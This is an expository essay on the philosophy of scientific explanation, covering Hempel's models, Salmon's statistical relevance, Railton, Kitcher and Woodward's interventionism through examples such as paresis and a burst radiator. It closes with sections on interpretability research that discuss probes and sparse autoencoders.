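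On either view, the rules of deduction cannot supply what is missing, because a valid deduction stays valid when someone adds an irrelevant premise about the pills or the spell. Salmon observed that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Anyone who cites the pills to explain why a man is not pregnant wrongly implies that they made a difference.

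## Can an outcome be explained if it could not have been predicted?

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that there are good explanations that nobody could have turned into predictions. His best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain.

Only people whose syphilis has gone through its earlier stages without penicillin can develop paresis. When a patient develops it, a doctor will say that untreated syphilis was the cause, and Scriven thought this a perfectly good explanation. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Salmon says that about 25 per cent of those whose untreated syphilis has reached the latent stage do. A doctor who knew only that the patient was in this group should have predicted that he would not develop it, and would have been wrong.

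Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to about 0.25. If one person in a hundred has untreated latent syphilis, then 0.25 per cent of the whole population will develop paresis. Learning that a patient belongs to the infected group multiplies his probability of paresis by 100, but the odds are still three to one against it.

Scriven made a similar argument about evolution. Biologists can often explain why a species survived or died out, although nobody could have predicted it. Suppose a volcano buries the lowlands of an island in ash, and of two lizard species there, only the one that climbs trees survives. A biologist can then explain that the species survived because it climbs trees, but even a biologist who knew about the climbing before the eruption might have had no idea that it would matter.

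Hempel had an answer to cases like this, because he claimed only that someone who knew the explanatory facts beforehand could have predicted the outcome. Someone who knew that the eruption was coming could have predicted which lizards would survive. He also discussed the extinction of the dinosaurs. Saying when they appeared and died out describes what happened without explaining it, and adding the theory of natural selection is not enough. A biologist would also need many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and the species they competed with. Hempel argued that hypotheses specific enough to make the extinction probable would also have supported a prediction that it would probably happen.

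This reply doesn't cover outcomes that remain improbable even given all the known facts. Suppose the eruption left the climbing lizards a one-in-five chance of surviving and the other species no chance. Climbing would still seem to explain why the climbers are there today, yet the right prediction would have been that both species would die out. Salmon regards evolutionary biology as a statistical theory and thinks Scriven's argument poses a serious problem for Hempel's account of statistical explanation. The argument isn't a problem for explanations that deduce an event from laws, since a deduction always supports a prediction.

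### Hempel's lottery ticket

Hempel argued that syphilis alone cannot adequately explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. Syphilis is only a necessary condition for paresis, and necessary conditions do not in general explain outcomes. If they did, we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, a large lottery, by pointing out that he had bought a ticket and that only people with tickets can win.

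Hempel was right that a factor can be necessary for an outcome without explaining it. Having a brain is necessary for paresis, but no doctor would cite it to explain the disease. Everybody has a brain, though, while only some people have syphilis or buy lottery tickets. If a man wins the lottery and his brother asks why he himself never wins, "You never buy a ticket" is a sensible answer. Buying a ticket sounds absurd as an explanation of the man's win because people who ask why someone won usually want to know why he won instead of the other people who bought tickets.

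The two cases also differ in probability. Buying one ticket in a million-ticket lottery raises a person's chance of first prize from zero to one in a million, while untreated syphilis raises the chance of paresis to one in four. Hempel could give this difference little weight, because he required a probability fairly close to 1, and both are well below that.

Hempel discussed a similar example, in which a doctor says that pneumonia killed a patient, although most people with pneumonia recover. He replied that having pneumonia does not by itself explain the death. If the doctor adds that the pneumonia was very severe and the patient old or weak, the death may become probable, and the doctor then has an explanation. But the same facts would have let the doctor predict the death with the same probability. So the doctor has either said too little to explain the death or said enough to predict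 it. This general strategy is persuasive when there are more facts to find, but less so when there are none, because Hempel then has to say that an event with a known and necessary cause has no explanation.

### Why the mayor and not his neighbour

In a later version of the example, the patient is the mayor of a small town and the only person there who has had syphilis. Kitcher, building on van Fraassen's account of why-questions, argues that "Why did the mayor develop paresis?" can be several questions, and that citing the mayor's syphilis answers only some of them. Van Fraassen called the alternatives the questioner has in mind, together with what actually happened, the contrast class. An explanation that takes account of those alternatives is a contrastive explanation.

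A well-known joke depends on mistaking one contrast class for another. When a priest asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

Someone may ask why the mayor developed paresis when his healthy neighbour did not. The mayor's syphilis explains this difference, because the neighbour never had syphilis and so could not have developed paresis. But a doctor with several syphilitic patients may ask why the mayor developed paresis when another patient with untreated syphilis did not. Syphilis does not explain that difference, because both men had it. The doctor would have to find another factor that distinguishes people with syphilis who develop paresis from those who don't.

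Kitcher thinks that a full explanation is always a deduction, a position he calls "deductive chauvinism". He finds a deduction here by assuming that someone in the town developed paresis and asking why it was the mayor. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, and the mayor was the only person in town with syphilis, so it had to be the mayor. The probability that the mayor would develop paresis was 0.25 before anyone fell ill, but it is 1 given that someone in the town developed it.

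This preserves the link between explanation and deduction by narrowing what the doctor has explained. If anyone in the town developed paresis, the syphilis explains why it was the mayor, but it doesn't explain why anyone developed it. Kitcher accepts this. If some unknown factor always leads to paresis in people with syphilis, the syphilis is part of an explanation that doctors have yet to complete. If there is no such factor, he holds, nobody can explain why the mayor developed paresis while other people with syphilis did not.

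### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

Salmon concluded instead that an event can be explained even if its probability was low. The vitamin C example had shown that a high probability is not enough for an explanation, and in a paper he gave in 1963 he used psychotherapy to argue that it is not necessary either. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients lose a certain neurotic symptom during therapy and only 10 per cent of similar patients lose it without therapy. Then the therapy can be part of the explanation when a patient loses the symptom, even though this was improbable. This is why medical researchers compare treated patients with a control group instead of just counting recoveries.

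His statistical-relevance model turns this into a theory of explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an explanation of why a patient with a streptococcal infection recovered quickly has three parts: the probability of quick recovery among all patients with the infection, the probability in each group when those patients are divided by the relevant factors, and the group this patient belongs to.

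The division must be homogeneous, meaning that the groups have different probabilities of recovery and that no further factor would change the probability within any group. Here treatment and the strain's resistance are the only relevant factors, and resistance matters only if the patient takes penicillin, so two groups are enough: treated patients without the resistant strain, and everyone else. In the encyclopedia's example, half of all patients recover quickly, but only a tenth of untreated patients with a resistant strain do. The following figures for 1,000 patients fit both rates.

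| Group | Patients | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, strain not resistant | 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Untreated, or strain resistant, or both | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

On Salmon's model, three facts explain why a treated patient with an ordinary strain recovers quickly: the probability of quick recovery is 0.5 for all patients, it is 0.9 and 0.1 in the two groups, and this patient belongs to the group with 0.9. If a treated patient with a resistant strain recovers quickly, the same figures explain that recovery just as well, except that this patient belongs to the group with 0.1. The explanation need only include all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones, and give the right probabilities.

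Many people will find this hard to accept, because the resistant strain made quick recovery less likely. We would normally say that the patient recovered in spite of the strain, not because of it. Salmon can reply that the explanation includes this information, since its figures show that the strain lowered the chance of recovery. But then "explaining" an event means giving all the information that bears on it, for or against, which is broader than what the word means in the doctor's remark about syphilis.

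### The same explanation for opposite outcomes

The model also has the odd consequence that the same facts explain why one patient recovered quickly and why another did not. Of the 500 treated patients with an ordinary strain, 450 recover quickly and 50 do not, and the explanation for each patient consists of the same three statements.

Neither of Hempel's models allows the same circumstances to explain both an outcome and its opposite. Contradictory conclusions cannot validly follow from consistent premises, and two outcomes that exclude each other cannot both have a probability close to 1. Hempel and Oppenheim had relied on the same idea when they objected that empathy would "explain" equally well why a bombed town lost heart or became defiant. Salmon acknowledges in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that philosophers had long held, as a basic principle, that circumstances which explain an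 event on one occasion cannot explain its absence on another.

Salmon rejected the principle because of how chance works. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and nothing about an individual toss determines how it will land. When it lands tails, we know everything there is to know about why, just as we do when it lands heads. He concluded that we understand the improbable outcomes of a chance process as well as the probable ones. If so, anyone who accepts that the probable outcomes have explanations must accept that the improbable ones have the same explanations. The only alternative is to say that neither has an explanation, as the philosophers Wolfgang Stegmüller and Georg Henrik von Wright did.

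Salmon argued that we can give up the principle and still reject empty explanations. Suppose a sick man's family say that he recovered because God willed it, and would also have said that God willed his death if he had died. Their explanation is empty, according to Salmon, because they have no independent way of finding out what God wills. A doctor can test a strain for resistance and count recoveries, and may discover that the figures are wrong. The story about the bombed town also fails by this standard, because it comes with no probability that anyone could check.

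The strep example is also less troubling than it looks, because real patients differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how strong they are or how soon they started taking penicillin. If such differences determine who recovers quickly, the two groups are not homogeneous. Dividing them further would eventually produce groups in which either everybody recovers quickly or nobody does, and then no single explanation would fit both outcomes.

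Kitcher makes this point about another of Salmon's examples, a generation of pea plants in which three quarters have red flowers and one quarter white. Salmon held that belonging to this generation explains a plant's colour, whether red or white. Kitcher answers that a white plant is white because it inherited the white form of a gene from both parents, and that this explanation involves no probability and does not apply to the red plants.

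So the same facts explain opposite outcomes only if some chance remains after every relevant factor has been taken into account. That may be true of radioactive decay, but few people believe it is true of strep infections. In medicine, a complete explanation of Salmon's kind would also be impossibly long. Twenty relevant factors, each present or absent, can divide patients into more than a million groups. Salmon admitted that complete explanations on his model would be frightfully complex.

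### Deriving the chance

The philosopher Peter Railton (1978) proposed a model of explanation for events that truly happen by chance. He calls a system deterministic if its state at one instant is physically compatible with only one state at any other instant. In an indeterministic but lawful system, a complete description of the present state and all the true laws together imply only the probabilities of later states. A pseudo-random number generator, such as the one that usually picks a language model's next token, only imitates such a system.

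Railton's example is an unstable nucleus that decays by emitting an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. Forces in the nucleus form a barrier that the particle does not have enough energy to cross. It would stay inside for ever in classical physics, but in quantum mechanics it has a small probability of "tunnelling" through. Physicists can calculate this probability from the particle's energy and the height of the barrier.

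For uranium-238, the half-life, or the time in which half of a large number of nuclei decay, is about 4.5 billion years. The probability that a given nucleus decays within a time t is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The chance that a particular nucleus decays in a particular year is therefore about one in 6.5 billion. Even so, a gram of uranium-238 contains so many nuclei that about 12,000 of them decay every second.

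To explain why a nucleus u decayed last year, Railton would first derive the law for λ from quantum mechanics and the structure of the nucleus. He would then apply it:

```
Every uranium-238 nucleus has probability 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying within a time t
u was a uranium-238 nucleus at the start of the year
─────────────
u had a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of decaying within the year

(And u did decay within the year.)
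```

The conclusion deduced above the brackets is only that the decay had a certain probability. The sentence in brackets is added to the argument and is not a premise. If it were, the explanation would be circular, because u's decay would then explain itself. Railton accepted that his account does not show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. He claimed that it explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did". In his view, nothing more can be explained, because there is no reason why one chance outcome came about and not another.

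On this model, unlike in Hempel's account of statistical explanation, whether an explanation is correct doesn't depend on what people know. If a further factor affects the chance of decay, a law that leaves it out is false. Any explanation that used the law was wrong from the start, even if nobody could have known it.

Railton also required more than a law. Discussing the falling barometer, he said that even a law linking low air pressure to storms does not adequately explain a storm unless we also understand the mechanism behind the link. This is why he began with the barrier instead of just quoting the half-life.

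Railton later addressed the objection that doctors and historians hardly ever give such full explanations. He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that would set out every law, cause and mechanism behind an event. Nobody will ever write one, but an ordinary remark can explain an event by giving accurate information about part of its text. A doctor who says that the mayor had untreated syphilis gives such information, though far less than anyone would need to predict the paresis. Railton's distinction between the full text and information about it therefore allows for both Scriven's observation that brief answers can explain and Hempel's conviction that laws underlie them.

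### Do high probabilities explain better?

Salmon and Railton thought that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains an outcome. Richard Jeffrey had argued earlier that explanations of chance events are generally not arguments, but he made an exception for cases where the probability is overwhelming. When an ice cube melts in tepid water, for example, the chance that it would not have melted is too small to matter. Railton replied that such a case does not differ in principle from the decay of a single nucleus.

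In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, Strevens (2000) argued that physicists do not treat all probabilities alike, and that their explanations in statistical physics, past and present, count against the view that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains an outcome. He thought philosophers accepted that view because their idea of chance processes was too simple and they wrongly assumed that all probabilistic explanations have the same form.

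Statistical physics alone does not prove that high probabilities explain better, though it might suggest this. When someone opens a valve between a container full of gas and an empty one of the same size, the gas spreads through both. The standard explanation is that the molecules are spread out in almost all their possible arrangements. With only 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the original container is about one in 10³⁰. If a theory implied instead that the spreading was a fluke, physicists would look for another theory, but this could be because observing something that a theory makes very improbable is often evidence that the theory is false. Salmon and Railton were discussing how well a true theory explains an improbable event, and they could agree that physicists should prefer theories that fit the evidence.

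*A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2022) uses the term "explanatory elitism" for the view that a good explanation shows an outcome to have been highly probable, and argues that biology provides better tests of this view than physics does. The paper concludes that biologists favoured theories because they gave outcomes correct probabilities, which were not necessarily high. For example, Mendel's theory gives each second-generation pea plant a probability of one quarter of having white flowers. A rival theory that put the probability at nine tenths would make each white flower less surprising, but it would be a worse theory because only a quarter of the plants have white flowers.

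Kitcher has another account of why high probabilities seem to explain. If 90 per cent of patients like this one recover, doctors have probably found most of the conditions that together guarantee recovery. A high probability is therefore evidence that a complete deductive explanation is close. When there are no further conditions to find, as in quantum mechanics, he thinks the size of the probability no longer matters. This account fits the examples well, since it explains why a figure of 90 per cent is reassuring in medicine and why we would learn nothing extra about a single electron from the same figure.

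### Explaining only the chance

Someone might keep the deduction in Railton's explanation but drop the note that the event occurred. The explanation would then show why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying, but not why it decayed. The philosopher John Watkins defended a view of this kind in 1984. According to Salmon, he held that if a single microscopic event went one way rather than another truly by chance, there is no explanation of why it went that way.

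Suppose that each electron in a beam has a probability of 0.9 of bouncing off a barrier and 0.1 of tunnelling through it. One electron bounces off and another tunnels through. A physicist can explain why the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. She can also explain how it is possible for an electron to get through at all, which may be what a puzzled visitor wants to know. But since no earlier difference between the two electrons accounts for what they did, Kitcher holds that nothing explains why one tunnelled and the other did not. He also holds that nothing explains why the other electron bounced off, even though that was the likelier outcome.

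This view avoids the odd consequence of Salmon's model, because the explanation of a probability is the same whatever happens next. Salmon objected that everything consists of particles that obey quantum mechanics, so if nobody can explain chance events, perhaps nobody can explain any particular event. Watkins replied that large collections of particles are different. After 7.64 days, or two half-lives, 10 milligrams of radon will have decayed to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams. The sample contains more than 10¹⁹ atoms, and the chance of a result outside that range is so small that Watkins treated the statistical law as equivalent to one without exceptions. He could then deduce the result, and so explain it, although he could not explain the decay of any single atom.

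Watkins's reply does not help with paresis, where a single case is improbable but still seems to have an explanation. Salmon pressed this kind of objection with an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A machine never gives out a candy bar unless someone inserts a shilling, and occasionally, purely by chance, it keeps the shilling and gives out nothing. If someone inserts a shilling and gets a bar, the shilling caused the bar to come out, because no bar would have come out without it. But nobody could have deduced that the bar would come out. Those who accept only deductive explanations therefore have to say that we know what caused the bar to come out but cannot explain why it did.

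Questions of blame make the problem more pressing. Kitcher discusses Herman, a soldier who served where the government had tested atomic weapons and who later died of cancer. The probability of this type of cancer is 0.0001 in the general population and 0.02 for men with Herman's exposure. Most of the men who served with him, including his friend Arnold, did not develop it, and in the example only bad luck distinguishes Herman from Arnold. Salmon would say that the government is responsible because it partly caused Herman's death. Kitcher says that it is responsible because it increased Herman's risk of a harm that he then suffered. On his view, we can explain the greater risk but not why Herman, rather than Arnold, developed cancer. He admits that his account of responsibility needs further conditions, since the government would not be to blame if Herman had died of a heart attack first.

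The figures support a stronger claim than Kitcher makes. About 200 of 10,000 men with Herman's exposure would develop the cancer, compared with about one of 10,000 men without it. If the exposure adds cases to those that would have occurred anyway, it is responsible for about 199 of the 200. A doctor who knew about the exposure would have been right to predict that Herman would not develop the cancer, because the chance was only 2 per cent. Once he has developed it, the doctor can be more than 99 per cent confident that the exposure was a cause. With paresis, she can be certain that untreated syphilis was a cause, although only about a quarter of untreated cases lead to paresis.

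## Must an explanation cite a law?

A doctor who says that untreated syphilis caused the mayor's paresis has cited no law. Scriven thought that many good explanations are like this. In his favourite example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the edge of the table, and an ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. If someone asks how the carpet got stained, "I knocked over the ink" is a complete answer. Scriven said that a caveman could have given this explanation with the same certainty, and that the discovery of the laws of elasticity and inertia had made it no more certain.

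You would also find it hard to state a law if asked for one. An ink bottle doesn't tip over every time a knee hits the table. You could say that it tips over if the knee hits the table hard enough, but "hard enough" means little more than "hard enough to tip the bottle". A precise law would need to include the weight of the bottle, the width of its base and the force of the blow, and people who spill ink rarely know any of these.

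Salmon illustrates Scriven's view with a car radiator. It burst because someone left the car outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 12 Celsius). This explains one particular fact by citing others. If anybody questions the explanation, the owner can add that water expands when it freezes, but Scriven thought the explanation was satisfactory without that addition.

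### Hempel's hidden law

Hempel replied that anyone who says one event "caused" another is already claiming that there is a law. "The knee hit the table, and then the bottle fell" only reports two events in order. Someone who says that the first caused the second also claims, according to Hempel, that events of the first kind, in circumstances like these, are regularly followed by events of the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "hidden structure" argument, because on this account an unstated deduction lies behind a one-sentence explanation. The argument relies on the view that causation consists of regularities, so a philosopher who thinks that one event can bring about another without a regularity has no reason to accept it.

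Hempel argues in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* that people seldom mention the laws their explanations rely on because they take familiar laws for granted. We say that a lump of butter melted because somebody put it in a hot frying pan, and everyone can supply the law that butter melts when heated. He calls such explanations elliptical and thinks they are incomplete only in a harmless way.

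Hempel had more trouble saying which law explains the ink stain, because that depends on what needs explaining. If the question is why ink came out of a full, open bottle after it was knocked over, elementary fluid mechanics is enough. If the question is why the stain has exactly its present size and shape, nobody knows laws that would give the answer. But nobody would say that the knee explains the stain's exact size and shape either. Hempel thought that Scriven's explanation lay between these extremes, and that scientists could keep adding laws and facts to make it more precise.

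A similar gap appears in an explanation that Hempel took from Freud. In September, Freud mistakenly wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. He had few patients, and one had written that she would arrive on 20 October, so he attributed the slip to a wish that the date had already come. Hempel pointed out that even if wishes always show themselves in slips of the pen, it follows only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that date. He called this a partial explanation, and he did not think the gap was harmless, though he had thought so of the missing law about butter.

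Hempel also doubted the caveman's certainty. A caveman might assume that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, and so wrongly expect a stain from mercury spilt on a rug or from ink on specially treated fabric. If his explanation relied on that assumption, it relied on something false. This is a good argument against claiming that the explanation is beyond doubt, but the caveman could be wrong about mercury and still be right that the ink stained the carpet in front of him.

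### A part of the explanation or a reason to believe it

Scriven could accept that laws connect knees, bottles and carpets. He distinguished an explanation from the grounds for believing it, and counted laws among the grounds. On this view, the frost explains why the radiator burst, and the law that water expands when it freezes justifies that explanation.

Salmon connects this with an older idea that laws are rules of inference rather than statements of fact. "Silver conducts electricity" would be an "inference ticket", which entitles anyone who knows that a spoon is silver to conclude that it conducts. Hempel and Oppenheim required explanations to be valid arguments, but they did not require those arguments to state the rules of logic. If laws are rules too, an argument can also leave them unstated until somebody challenges it.

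Hempel had two main objections to the view that laws are rules for inferring one particular fact from another. First, scientists treat laws as statements, since they test them, accept or reject them, and derive some from others. Second, many laws are too complicated to work as such rules. For example, every metal has a melting point at atmospheric pressure. If a key is metal, this law lets us conclude only that there is some temperature below which the key is solid and above which it is not. That conclusion is partly general, because it covers every temperature below and above the melting point.

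He also asked why Scriven singled out laws. When we say that an ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature, we leave out that the water stayed near that temperature for long enough. We would have to mention this to justify the explanation, but it is a particular fact, not a law. If such facts can also count as grounds for an explanation rather than part of it, the line between the two becomes arbitrary. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) likewise argued that, as far as the distinction can be drawn, it does not undermine the covering-law model.

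The radiator example suggests that people can explain things without stating laws, as Scriven argued, but that their explanations often depend on general facts they leave out, as Hempel argued. Most liquids shrink when they freeze. Someone who assumed that water did too would not see why a cold night mattered to the radiator until they were told that water expands. A mechanic already knows this, so what a speaker has to say depends on the listener. But if water did not expand on freezing, the explanation would fail for both listeners, whether or not anyone had mentioned expansion.

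History is a harder case for Hempel, because historians often cannot say what general facts they rely on. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, the philosopher William Dray challenged the claim that a historical explanation is incomplete until someone specifies a law. A law that covered a particular decision might need so many conditions that the decision was its only instance, and Dray doubted that such a statement should be called a law. He thought historians commit themselves only to reasoning the same way if another such case turns up.

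Hempel answered that anyone who would draw the same conclusion in every such case has in effect accepted a general statement. He agreed that some statements are too specific to explain anything. "Anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia" only repeats that Hitler decided to invade Russia, since only Hitler is exactly like Hitler. But a statement can be truly general and still happen to have only one instance. This is logically correct but of little help to historians, because it does not tell them how to test a generalisation they will see applied only once.

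### A law that nobody needs to know

Donald Davidson took a position between Hempel's and Scriven's. He agreed with Hempel that wherever one event causes another, a law covers them. But he thought the law might describe the events in quite different terms from the explanation, and that a person can give the explanation without knowing the law.

One of Davidson's examples is a rock that breaks a window. A witness can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. She may know that fragile things tend to break when hit hard enough. Davidson thought that such generalisations give us evidence that there is a law, without telling us what it is. He did not regard them as rough versions of the law itself, which would be quantitative and would not use words like "fragile".

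Davidson applied the same idea to human action. A driver raises his arm because he wants to signal a turn. According to Davidson, this wish is a cause of the movement, but there is no strict law that people with that wish raise their arms. People have many wishes at once, and knowing one of them is seldom enough to tell which they will act on. In *Mental Events*, Davidson starts by assuming that mental events take part in cause and effect and that they fall under no strict laws. He reconciled the two assumptions by proposing that the same events also have physical descriptions, and that strict laws apply to them under those descriptions.

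This allows everyday explanations to be good without citing a law, but it makes the law almost irrelevant to them. If the driver's explanation is equally good whether or not anyone ever finds the law, we may learn something about causation from the law's existence without learning what makes the explanation good.

Suppose, to take another of Davidson's examples, that Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. Then the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. Davidson used this to show how silly it would be to look for a law about events on those pages, but it also shows that a true statement about a cause may explain nothing. A reader who hears that a hurricane flooded the town can work out that a weaker storm might have done less damage. The page numbers alone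 don't allow any inference of this kind, because the damage didn't depend on where the hurricane was reported.

### Rules with exceptions

Biologists and economists explain many things with generalisations that have known exceptions, such as Mendel's rule of segregation. A plant or animal usually carries two versions of a gene, and under the rule each version has a probability of one half of ending up in a given sperm, egg or pollen grain. The rule explains why a quarter of Mendel's second-generation pea plants have white flowers. A plant needs the white version from both parents to have white flowers, and each parent passes it on half the time.

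In some organisms, however, one version of a gene gets into far more than half of the reproductive cells, a phenomenon called meiotic drive. Suppose one parent passed on the white version 90 per cent of the time and the other passed it on half the time. Then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of the offspring would have white flowers. So Mendel's rule has exceptions, whereas Hempel expected a law to hold without exception.

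The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two views on whether Mendel's rule, which has exceptions, is a law. Sandra Mitchell emphasises other criteria for being a law and concludes that it is one, so explanations in biology can still satisfy the demand for laws. James Woodward thinks that such rules meet too few of the usual criteria to be laws but still explain, in which case explanations do not always need laws. According to the encyclopedia, the dispute is hard to settle without a better account of what laws are. Mitchell and Woodward agree, though, that Mendel's rule can explain why a quarter of the plants have white flowers even though it has exceptions, so an explanation does not need an exceptionless regularity.

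One could try to save the rule by adding "other things being equal", but this may turn it into "the rule holds except when it doesn't", which nobody could refute. Lange (2013) argues that such a clause can have a definite meaning even without a complete list of disturbing factors. Scientists need enough agreement about the standard examples to argue about whether a new factor resembles them, and they must be able to decide this without first checking whether the rule held. For example, a geneticist who finds a gene that destroys the pollen grains lacking it can classify it as a case of meiotic drive before counting any white flowers.

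### Holding under interventions

Woodward replaces the requirement for laws with a requirement for what he calls invariance. A generalisation is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes to change the factors it mentions, at least within some range of changes. It may fail outside that range, and it may apply to only one kind of object.

A bag hanging from a spring makes a simple example. The spring stretches by

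x = mg / k

where m is the mass of the bag, g is the acceleration of free fall and k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 50 newtons per metre, a bag of one kilogram stretches the spring by about 20 centimetres. Suppose someone asks why it has stretched that far. The equation connects the answer to what would have happened otherwise. A bag of half a kilogram would have stretched the spring by about 10 centimetres, and a spring twice as stiff would also have stretched by 10. On the moon, where g is about a sixth as large, the same bag would have stretched the original spring by only about 3 centimetres.

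Suppose that stretching this spring by more than 30 centimetres permanently deforms it. The equation then wrongly predicts a stretch of 98 centimetres for a five-kilogram bag, but it still explains the 20-centimetre stretch under a one-kilogram bag, which is well within the limit. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" has no exceptions, but we can't use it to work out what would happen if somebody joined or left the board. The narrow rule about one spring therefore explains more than the exceptionless statement about the board.

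An engineer who has tested the spring with several weights can explain why it stretched by 20 centimetres without knowing the deeper laws about the atoms in the steel. Someone who thinks explanations must cite laws can object that the equation works only because of those deeper laws. Knowing them would be valuable, since they would explain why the equation holds for the spring and why it stops holding at 30 centimetres. But if the engineer had to know them before she could explain the stretch, she would presumably also have to know whatever explains them.

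Interventions also show which quantity explains the other. We can rearrange the equation as m = kx / g and deduce the bag's mass from the spring's stretch, just as we can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow. But if someone pulls the bag down by hand until the spring has stretched by 25 centimetres, the bag still has a mass of one kilogram, so the stretch does not explain the mass.

According to Woodward's test, as given by Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. The weight of the bag passes this test because hanging a heavier one would stretch the spring further, but a barometer's reading doesn't count as a cause of a storm, since tampering with the barometer wouldn't bring one on.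 The test also covers paresis because it includes changes in probability. Treating a patient's syphilis in time would reduce his probability of developing paresis from about 0.25 to zero.

The test does not require a strict law, but it uses the words "possible" and "would", which Hempel's generation wanted to explain in other terms. Woodward's account leaves that difficulty in place but makes the disputed claims easier to check, because people can often carry out the intervention.

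### Parts, activities and organisation

Other philosophers think that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. In Millière and Buckner's description of this view, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does to the others, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. They contrast this with merely redescribing the phenomenon and with deriving it from laws or observed regularities.

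The burst radiator has a mechanism of this kind. Its parts are the water, the metal walls and the cap. On a cold night the water freezes, expands and pushes against the walls. The organisation matters because ice in an open bucket could rise and do no harm, while a sealed radiator full of water leaves it no room. This mechanism explains more than the rule "radiators without antifreeze burst in hard frosts", which is useful but doesn't explain why antifreeze helps or show whether draining the water would work just as well.

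Neuroscientists look for mechanisms at several levels, from the molecules that carry signals between cells to the systems behind memory and learning. To find out what a part does, they intervene on it, for example with drugs that act on particular receptors or with optogenetics, in which they genetically modify neurons so that light can switch them on or off. If an animal stops responding to a sound when researchers silence one group of cells, but not when they silence a neighbouring group, they have evidence that the first group contributes to the response.

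A law can show how to control a phenomenon without describing its mechanism. The equation for the spring includes nothing about the mechanism inside the steel, yet we can use it to work out exactly how to make the spring stretch half as far. Millière and Buckner's claim that mechanisms reveal ways to control a phenomenon that laws and descriptions do not is therefore too strong. Mechanistic explanations also need generalisations. The account of the radiator relies on water expanding when it freezes, which it does at ordinary pressures, but above roughly 2,000 atmospheres water freezes into kinds of ice that are denser than the liquid. Mechanists therefore don't need exceptionless laws, only generalisations that hold in the conditions where the mechanism operates.

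### What a feature explains in a network

Interpretability researchers mostly look for mechanisms in this sense. Millière and Buckner compare them to neuroscientists, and say the researchers aim to link parts of a network and patterns of activation to particular abilities, such as translation or arithmetic. The researchers know no strict laws about features, and they don't need any if the mechanists are right. But they do need generalisations of the form "when this feature is active, the network does that", and these hold only for some inputs.

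Researchers can look for features by training a probe, a separate small program that predicts some property of the text from the network's activations. A probe might tell verbs from nouns almost perfectly without showing that the network uses the difference. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that would not show that the pond used the word. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information.

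Even a successful intervention may not settle what a feature means. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish. English does not mark the sex of "the doctor", but Spanish requires a choice, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". A single neuron in the model controls this choice. In the imagined training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, in which case it would be harmlessly applying Spanish grammar.

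Ablating the neuron would show that it helps to produce "el", but not whether mentions of doctors or of men activate it. To find that out, researchers need out-of-distribution texts that mention one without the other, such as "The doctor lost her stethoscope" and "The man lost his stethoscope". Both explanations fit all the training texts equally well, but they differ on what the model would have done if the doctor had been a woman.

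### How far findings about features carry over

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features. This is a second, smaller network that they train on the activations from one layer of the model they want to understand. If each activation is a list of N numbers, the autoencoder converts it into a longer list of M numbers, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild the original from it:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

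Here x is the original list, b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. The directions form a kind of dictionary, and because only a few are present at once, researchers hope that each stands for something recognisable, such as Australia or a request for help with a crime.

The dictionary depends on the texts that produced the activations. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on a single model. Many chat models refuse harmful requests, and the researchers identified a "refusal" feature from chat-formatted text. According to Lee and colleagues, the feature did not carry over when the model received web text instead.

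A finding about refusals in chat might appear to fail on web text for two reasons. The model might process web text differently, so that the direction that produces refusals in chat no longer produces them. Or the model might use the same direction in both, but an autoencoder trained on web text has no entry for it. Refusals are rare in ordinary web pages, so an entry for them would improve such an autoencoder very little. Researchers could distinguish these cases by adding the original direction to the model's activations while it reads web text. If the model then starts to refuse, the finding holds for web text too, and the apparent failure came only from the autoencoder.

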